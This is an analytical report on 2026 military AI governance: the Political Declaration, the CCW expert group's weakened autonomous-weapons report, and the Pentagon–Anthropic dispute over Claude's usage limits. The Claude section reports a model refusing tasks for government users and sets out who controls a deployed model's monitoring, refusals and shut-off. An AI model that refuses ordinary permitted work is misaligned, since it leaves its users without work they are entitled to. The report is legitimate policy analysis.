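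The memorandum focuses mainly on speed and gives only limited clues about what will change. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That could support a strong duty of supervision. But the memorandum doesn't mention human judgement, and it refers to "human oversight" only when it accuses America's competitors of neglecting it.

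Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon AI memo in January "apparently removed" the judgement requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says more cautiously that the memo implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. This seems closer to the truth, because in June the president ordered an update of the directive and a Pentagon official described the directive as current policy. Neither would make much sense if the memo had already repealed the directive's central requirement.

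Others are concerned about the update itself. A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) expected that the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. This would be less alarming than a general relaxation, but a drone that only finds targets might count as lower-risk even when its reports lead directly to strikes.

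The Senate bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and write some of the directive's testing rules into law. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update, since he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he favoured legislation on human decisions to use force. A law would at least stop the Pentagon from dropping the requirement on its own. However, the bill doesn't define that judgement, so the Pentagon could still change what counts as "appropriate" in practice.

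### No enforcement, no prohibition, and a rival to the treaty talks

The Declaration has no inspectors, deadlines or procedure for complaints. Endorsers promise to implement the measures and to "release appropriate information" about how they do so, but they choose what to release. If one of them deployed the ranking program without testing it, the others might never find out.

Steene and Jenks call the declaration "only a first step" and put their hopes in regular meetings where governments share what they have learned. The first, in March 2024, brought together 161 participants from 60 countries. There the endorsers planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair. At such meetings, a small army that has never tested an AI system may learn more from another country's testers than it would from a treaty article. But this defence of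 the declaration depends on the meetings continuing and on governments being willing to discuss failures.

Another objection is that the Declaration doesn't rule out any weapon or practice. Its defenders can reply that IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, that measure B tells states to comply with the law, and that a weapons ban doesn't belong in a list of measures that also covers payroll software. This reply is reasonable for autonomous weapons, because the 2023 joint draft articles, which the United States co-sponsored, did include prohibited weapons. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because the drafters had already included a firm limit and then removed it.

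The angriest criticism came from an official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. The worry is understandable, since a government that dislikes binding rules can endorse the Declaration and say that it has acted. But the United States opposed a treaty long before it wrote the Declaration, and Russia could block one in the CCW regardless of US policy. Endorsers also say they will promote the measures in other forums "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" there.

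A government can endorse the Declaration and still support binding rules. Austria joined Brazil and Chile in 2018 in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, and in 2024 it took on a role in the Declaration's working groups while still campaigning for a treaty. Endorsement may have replaced support for binding rules among less committed governments, but that is difficult to establish, because they might have done little to support a treaty anyway.

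### The REAIM summits and the Declaration's standing

The United States launched the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, but the summits have produced their own separate, non-binding texts. In 2023 governments agreed on a general "call to action" that invited states to develop national frameworks and principles. Russia was not invited, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were among the states that didn't endorse it. The next two texts were more specific, and the major powers gradually stopped endorsing them.

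| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | 57 governments | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Digital Pakistan reports that the A Coruña principles emphasise human responsibility for AI weapons, clear command structures, risk assessment and training. Most of this is also in the Declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the countries that supported the principles.

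Commentators give different reasons for the low turnout. In Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) adds that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst, Jin, who thinks that Washington wanted to avoid transparency constraints, while Beijing found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin's explanation of Washington's decision fits only partly, because the Declaration already commits the United States to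 releasing some information. But Washington decides what to release, and may not have wanted to commit to more.

The Declaration's standing is now uncertain. NSPM-11 neither mentions nor withdraws it. The memorandum requires rigorous testing, reliability and the ability to correct a system's behaviour, so the administration still accepts some of the Declaration's practices as domestic policy. Its refusal at A Coruña suggests it is less interested in promoting them abroad. The other endorsers can keep applying the measures without American leadership, but the United States organised the first plenary and was due to chair part of the follow-up work. The United States could also abandon the Declaration without telling anyone, since a political statement has no withdrawal procedure.

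## The 2026 consensus report of the Group of Governmental Experts

In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons, trying to turn their national policies into a text that the whole Group could adopt. The articles would have prohibited weapons that nobody could use in accordance with IHL, and set out measures to help armed forces use the others lawfully. Delegates call this combination a "two-tier approach". The sponsors based both tiers on existing law.

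The Group did not adopt the articles, but its own drafts came to use the same two tiers, which other countries had also proposed. In 2024 the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. According to a United Nations transcript, he later told a preparatory committee that he had built it from states' proposals and the Group's earlier work. The Group met formally for thirty days over three years.

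### The draft of December 2025

Much of the version of 18 December 2025 resembles national policies and earlier declarations. "Context-appropriate" was Britain's word. The limits on targets, duration and area are similar to the parameters that Australian commanders set at stage 6 of their system of control. The 2023 Political Declaration also has measures on unintended bias, automation bias and training. The clause that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine closely follows guiding principle (b). Several governments had used similar language by then, so most of these phrases are hard to credit to a single country.

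In the GGE on LAWS draft, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

- Chain of command. Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
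- Foreseeable effects. Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Stable mission parameters. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation.
- A way to stop. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
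- Place and targets. Forces keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers. Its commanders might let it fly for two hours and attack at most twice. After the second attack it would have to return, even if a third launcher was in plain view. If it found no launchers, its software could not infer from passing traffic that they were inside barns and then attack barns.

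An army could take all these measures before launch. Even a self-destruct timer might satisfy the clause on stopping the drone, because the December draft allowed it as an alternative to deactivation by a person. So the draft already allowed people to exercise control in advance. A separate list of life-cycle measures also included context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of the weapon.

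According to Digital Watch, the rolling text of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft provided that states should ensure human control, but no longer made its absence a separate ground for prohibition.

### The last week

The Group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that dropped one paragraph and softened others. Switzerland called it a minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium argued that "the only way to build from here is up", according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea thought the Group had already reached its goal.

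More cuts followed. On Friday evening the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that let the Group keep the official date of 4 September while it negotiated into the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch (2026) holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible for weakening provisions that had wide support. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the rolling text of 5 June. Together with the Chair's own remarks, these accounts point to the following changes since December:

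| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Limits on operation | Targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements dropped |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Dropped by July |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
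| Making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States refrain from it | Clause dropped |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", within each state's own obligations |
| Review after modification | If the impact is significant | Clause dropped |
| Use and effects of the weapon | People understand them | People can understand them |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Reference dropped |

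### Control in paragraph 36

The Group settled on "control and human judgement", the order that Israel and the United Kingdom had wanted. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan had defined the two terms in the older phrase separately in September 2025. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control meant being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The new wording expressly describes only judgement as human, so it leaves open the possibility of machine control, which Pakistan had feared.

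"Context-appropriate" seems to have disappeared earlier, between December and July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft, refers simply to "human judgement and control". The idea probably survives, because most of the remaining measures depend on circumstances. Removing the word doesn't help critics of the British policy much, since the Group did not replace it with a minimum.

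Hankyoreh 21 reports only that the talks dropped the limit on the number of engagements, so the limits on targets, duration and area apparently stayed. Dropping that limit hardly matters for a drone that carries two missiles. But an army might send forty such drones into the valley under a single order. They could make eighty attacks in two hours, and each attack may change the conditions for the next, for instance if ambulances arrive. The limits on duration and area reduce this danger but do not remove it.

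It is less clear what happened to the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters. According to Hankyoreh 21, the June text would have barred any substantial change to an operating weapon's targets or mission parameters unless a human made or approved it, and this clause is missing from the final report. But a United Nations transcript shows that on the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still interpreting paragraph 36(d) as allowing "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. Turkey would have had no reason to say this unless the paragraph dealt with mission parameters. Either the Group deleted the rule in its last few hours, or it replaced the June wording with something weaker.

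If the rule is gone entirely, that is the most serious loss for anyone who thinks people can control a weapon in advance. The drone's commanders judged that attacks on rocket launchers in this valley would be lawful, but they made no judgement about barns. If the software can add barns to its target list by itself, their judgement no longer covers what the drone does, however carefully they made it.

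### Forecasts

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. The ICRC considered this prohibition essential. Hankyoreh 21 reports that on 2 September Israel asked the Group to keep only the word "limited". In Israel's view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require that the weapon's effects be foreseeable, since unexpected things happen all the time in battle. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law.

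Austria found the objections hard to understand, since the clause had long been in the text unquestioned. That complaint is about procedure, and a clause can be wrong even if nobody noticed for two years. The wording of Additional Protocol I also gives Israel some support. It prohibits attacks whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires, and does not mention anticipating those effects.

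However, Israel's own account of the human role relies on decisions people make before launch, and those decisions depend on forecasts. If planners cannot predict what a drone will do in the valley, they have no real control over it after launch unless someone can call it back. The clause Israel opposed would have tested for the kind of control Israel relies on.

The American argument is stronger as a matter of law, since removing the clause changed no state's obligations if it merely repeated IHL. But a general duty to comply with IHL is hard to test against, whereas an engineer can measure how often a weapon's effects differ from the forecast. The ICRC valued the clause partly for this reason. It read the prohibition together with the requirements of predictability and reliability, as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

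### Tests and records

Those requirements went too. The June text called for states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of their autonomous weapons to a sufficient degree. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, according to Hankyoreh 21. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions the next day:

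- Predictability means being able to form reliable expectations of the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability means being able to understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.
- Traceability means recording, preserving and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour.

Turkey argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve it but insisted that the systems still had to be predictable. Another United Nations transcript shows that Australia and Singapore had already supported putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the disputed words, which would have answered Turkey's point. But the group decides by consensus, so a delegation that would rather have no clause can block even a good compromise by continuing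 to object.

The United Kingdom said that some delegates seemed to think traceability meant tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Engineers generally use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's history, including where its data came from and how it reached an output. The British delegate did not object to the concept but would have preferred to mention only explainability.

Traceability in the engineers' sense matters a great deal if people exercise control at many stages. If the drone attacked a lorry full of farm workers, investigators would want to know which version of the software it was running, what the testers had measured, and whether anyone had changed the target list after the legal review. Without records, they might not be able to tell whose decision failed. The head of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21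 that the deletion weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident. States may still keep such records under their own rules, as the 2023 Declaration and the British directive recommend or require, but the Group's report no longer calls for them.

Neither Human Rights Watch nor Hankyoreh 21 lists testing among the losses. The December draft had called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By September some delegations were asking the Group to put "realistic" back. Australia said such simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico wanted tests that reflect how unpredictable combat is. The British delegate thought simulations might be unnecessary where a state could establish a weapon's performance by other means. That is sensible for a simple system but less so for the drone, because an army can't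 repeatedly fly it over an inhabited village. Simulations may be the only way to find out how it would behave there.

The purpose of testing also changed slightly. In December, states were to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". On 3 September the Chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft would instead ensure that people can understand them. An army could meet this version by providing a clear manual, even if no operator had read it, so operators' actual understanding would depend on the training measures.

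### Legal review and the early stages

The changes to legal review are harder to assess. The December draft said every state "should" review new autonomous weapons, in addition to meeting its legal obligations. Turkey's statement lists paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among the paragraphs that use "must". However, the Chair had reworded that paragraph to accommodate states' differing obligations, and Turkey reads it that way. The text has therefore changed from a recommendation to all states into a stricter duty for states that were already obliged to conduct reviews.

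Ukraine wanted to go further. Its delegate told the Group that some countries outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures, while some parties to the protocol have none. He considered review an emerging standard of international law and thought the paragraph might help it develop. The United Kingdom accepted the narrower language of guiding principle (e) and saw more value in encouraging states to share their review practices voluntarily.

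Delegates also discussed the December draft's clause on reviewing modified weapons. It applied to modifications with a "significant" impact, but the British delegate preferred "material", a term that lawyers who review weapons already use. Ukraine explained that the clause did not duplicate the paragraph on new weapons, because it covered changes to existing ones. According to Hankyoreh 21, the final report contains no such clause.

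A state with its own rule on modifications, such as Britain, can keep applying it. In other states, lawyers may have to argue that an updated weapon counts as a new one. This matters more for drones than for cannons, because armies seldom rebuild a cannon but might update a drone's software every month. If lawyers reviewed only the first version, the army could by the end of the year be using a weapon whose behaviour no lawyer has examined.

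The Chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations states already have. He suggested future negotiations could return to the matter. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Australia had been willing to accept the paragraph if a later instrument set out exceptions, such as one for developing countermeasures.

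According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also omitted earlier references to design and development. The December version required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account "in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. The idea of a life cycle survives in a weaker form. The Chair said the report contained risk-mitigation measures "relevant at various stages of the life cycle", which is close to the wording of the 2019 guiding principle, but he did not mention a general duty to ensure human control across the whole life cycle.

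This result is odd because the United States had told the Group since 2018 that much of the human role lies in the early stages. Perhaps it wants credit for control at those stages without accepting obligations there. A more charitable explanation is that, apart from legal review, most of IHL regulates what armed forces do in a conflict, not what engineers do years earlier. The American delegate said on 3 September that his main concern was to state the law accurately. Human Rights Watch does not specify which country asked for which deletion. The report gives less support than the December draft did to anyone who wants to rely on early control, because it requires less of the people who would exercise it.

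### The readings that states put on record

At the last formal meeting before the adoption, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Other delegations lose little by accepting the first point, since even Norway and Pakistan had already conceded it.

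Turkey's remarks on customary law could matter more. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding, and it applies even to states that have not signed a treaty. A text adopted by consensus may later serve as evidence that such a rule exists. Turkey therefore put on record that it accepted the report as a "technical reference" and that its consent did not mean the paragraphs reflected settled custom. Ukraine, by contrast, hoped that the paragraph on legal review would help a standard to develop. Turkey added that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

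Paragraph 25 describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Chair put on record his own reading that this depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which someone designed it. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. The paragraph covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components. The Chair thought that both versions meant the same. Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), because a loose network of sensors and software could operate together with a weapon without being necessary to it. The difference in wording could also affect whether the paragraph covers a general-purpose model.

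### What the ICRC still finds missing

The ICRC thought the July draft was a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would acquire them. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows officers to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The final report doesn't address police use because it covers only the law that applies in armed conflict.

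The other addition would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them or where they are. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A planner who authorises an attack can be fairly sure that a tank will still be a lawful target two hours later, but can't be sure of this for the bus.

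This proposal fits the idea of controlling weapons in advance better than the other does, because it would confine them to targets about which an early judgement is likely to remain correct. Planners would still need limits on area and time to protect people near a target, such as those in a clinic beside a parked tank. The proposal would also prevent these weapons from being used in some lawful attacks, such as one on a civilian lorry carrying an army's ammunition, though a commander could still attack the lorry with a weapon that a person aims. The December draft contained an earlier version of the restriction, so the ICRC was asking the Group to restore something it had provisionally accepted.

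### The Review Conference

According to a United Nations transcript, in March the Chair had not planned to include recommendations on what should follow the Group's work, but the final report recommends that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the Group will continue. Both recommendations went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

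Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But these governments had supported versions that predated the final week's deletions.

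At the preparatory committee in September, chaired by Peru's ambassador, delegations were already far apart on the Group's next mandate. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom hoped for a mandate with broad support, but did not say that it had to lead to a treaty. Russia had some support from Turkey, which had put on record that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

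In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, describes an all-night session that ended shortly before five on Saturday morning without overcoming Russian objections. The same outlet had reported before the conference that the United States was also trying to block binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) calls the outcome minimal.

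The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the Group must now "elaborate by consensus" the instrument itself rather than formulate "elements of an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the drafting will continue until 2028, and the parties left it to the Group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. As the Group also works by consensus, Russia can block that recommendation just as it blocked the treaty mandate. Any party can also propose changes to the September text. Austria, for example, could try to restore the rule on modified weapons, but it would need the agreement of the countries that accepted the rule's removal.

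## Commercial AI models in US military use

In late summer 2026, while the Group was cutting duties from its report, two American courts were deciding a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a general-purpose model that the Pentagon already used. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The evidence in the case shows in unusual detail what a developer can still control once an armed force has its model.

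### Models, contracts and tasks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In November 2024 Palantir, a software contractor, announced that it would offer them the model on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, which it gets through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors, called integrators, built Claude into their own products, and some of them deal with the Pentagon far more closely than Anthropic does.

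The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the firm, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

The Pentagon's permitted uses of Claude are easier to establish than its actual uses. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A federal appeals court wrote in an April order that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with "various military operations" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). That phrase does not establish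 whether Claude summarised reports, drafted plans or proposed targets.

Claude can also work as an agent. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how forces could deploy it to classify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met, and launch a weapon, though the court was not describing a weapon already in service.

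By September 2026 the Pentagon was replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials also described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Tuning is further training, which can change what a model refuses to do, so whoever tunes a model takes over part of the developer's control.

### The conflict with Iran

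The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could include older image-recognition software as well as general-purpose models. "Final" means only that the human decision comes last, not that people had enough time or information when they approved a strike.

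Claude may have been among the tools. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and in April the appeals court was still referring to an active military conflict. This is an inference from dates and doesn't show that Claude contributed to any particular strike.

The court record describes a dispute about one overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in that operation when speaking to a software vendor that supports military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took this as a sign that the firm might interfere with operations. The record doesn't make clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the job was right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before 27 February that the firm had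 no objection to that use, so the episode can't be evidence about strikes after that date.

### The two limits

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors as well.

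Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A more capable model might overcome this objection, but it would worsen the problem Anthropic saw with surveillance. The firm argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agent might combine location records, purchases and social media posts into a profile of every person in a city, even if officials could lawfully obtain each item separately.

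Michael's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted a place in the chain of decisions. He said the firm's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If that was the offer, it was a bad one, because a ship's crew with fifteen seconds to stop a missile has no time to call a company. However, the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that his firm had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

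Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the firm's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, these threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

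More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal designations followed in early March. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises these orders for members of Congress. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

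OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". OpenAI may have relied partly on technical protections where Anthropic wanted a contractual ban, but an angry memo by a competitor is poor evidence of what the deal contained. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

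### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) pointed out the difference between the statutes in its brief to the appeals court.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
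| Ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. The government's argument had changed during the lawsuit. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of a corrupted update, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

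The appeals court drew a different conclusion from much the same history and upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Stanciuc (2026) quotes his view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

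The statutes' wording may explain part of the disagreement, since the 2018 act can apply to a supplier that isn't an adversary. Claude did refuse prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in one incident, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Katsas's concern applies even when a supplier acts in good faith, because a commander who can't tell whether a model will refuse a task halfway through an operation can't safely plan around it. Testers can find many refusals by trying the prompts that forces expect to use, but a general-purpose model will also receive prompts that nobody expected.

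Both rulings can be in force at once. Lin's judgment removes the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens all defence contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though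 three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Congress may change the rules on supply chain risk designations first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a clause in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

The break was never complete. In April 2026, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers also said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A model can therefore affect a weapon through the engineers who use it, even if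 the weapon doesn't contain the model.

### Who held each control

The best evidence about control over Claude Gov comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government didn't rebut his account of the firm's access and relied on his description of the testing. On that evidence, the controls were divided as follows:

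| Control | Who held it | Effect once the model was in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anthropic | Had already shaped the model's abilities and errors |
| Refusals | Anthropic, through training | The model could decline a task without anyone at the firm knowing |
| Usage policy | Anthropic set it and its platform partners agreed to it | A contractual promise that the firm could not enforce technically |
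| Version | Anthropic trained each one; the Pentagon and cloud providers tested it before approval | The approved version stayed the same until someone replaced it |
| Access | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic could decline to supply another version |
| Monitoring | Software recorded a risk score for each prompt; Anthropic could see neither | Could not block or change anything |
| Shut-off | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic had no means of disabling the model |

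Suppose a contractor connects Claude Gov to a drone's camera and missile release, and tells it to find and destroy rocket launchers on trucks. This would probably break the usage policy, but Anthropic would have no way of noticing. The monitoring software might give the prompts a high risk score, but that would matter only if somebody on the government's side read it and acted. Anthropic couldn't recall the model. If it learned of the drone later, it could complain about a breach of contract or refuse to supply the next version.

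Only Anthropic's training might stop the drone during the mission, by leading the model to refuse. That would be a crude safeguard, because the model receives only what the contractor's software sends it, and a prompt to pick which of six vehicles most resembles a launcher may look harmless. A refusal could also come at a bad moment, such as when the drone is supposed to warn its operator that a school bus has stopped beside the target.

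The dispute hardly touched on the contractor's most important control, which is choosing the tools an agent can use. An agent without access to the missile release can't fire the missile, whatever its usage policy permits. The contractor builds the connection between the agent and the release to the Pentagon's requirements, so the contractor and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, would decide whether to create an autonomous weapon.

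This division applies to a model that runs on government systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. An armed force that used that version would give Anthropic more power over its operations and gain an outside check on its staff.

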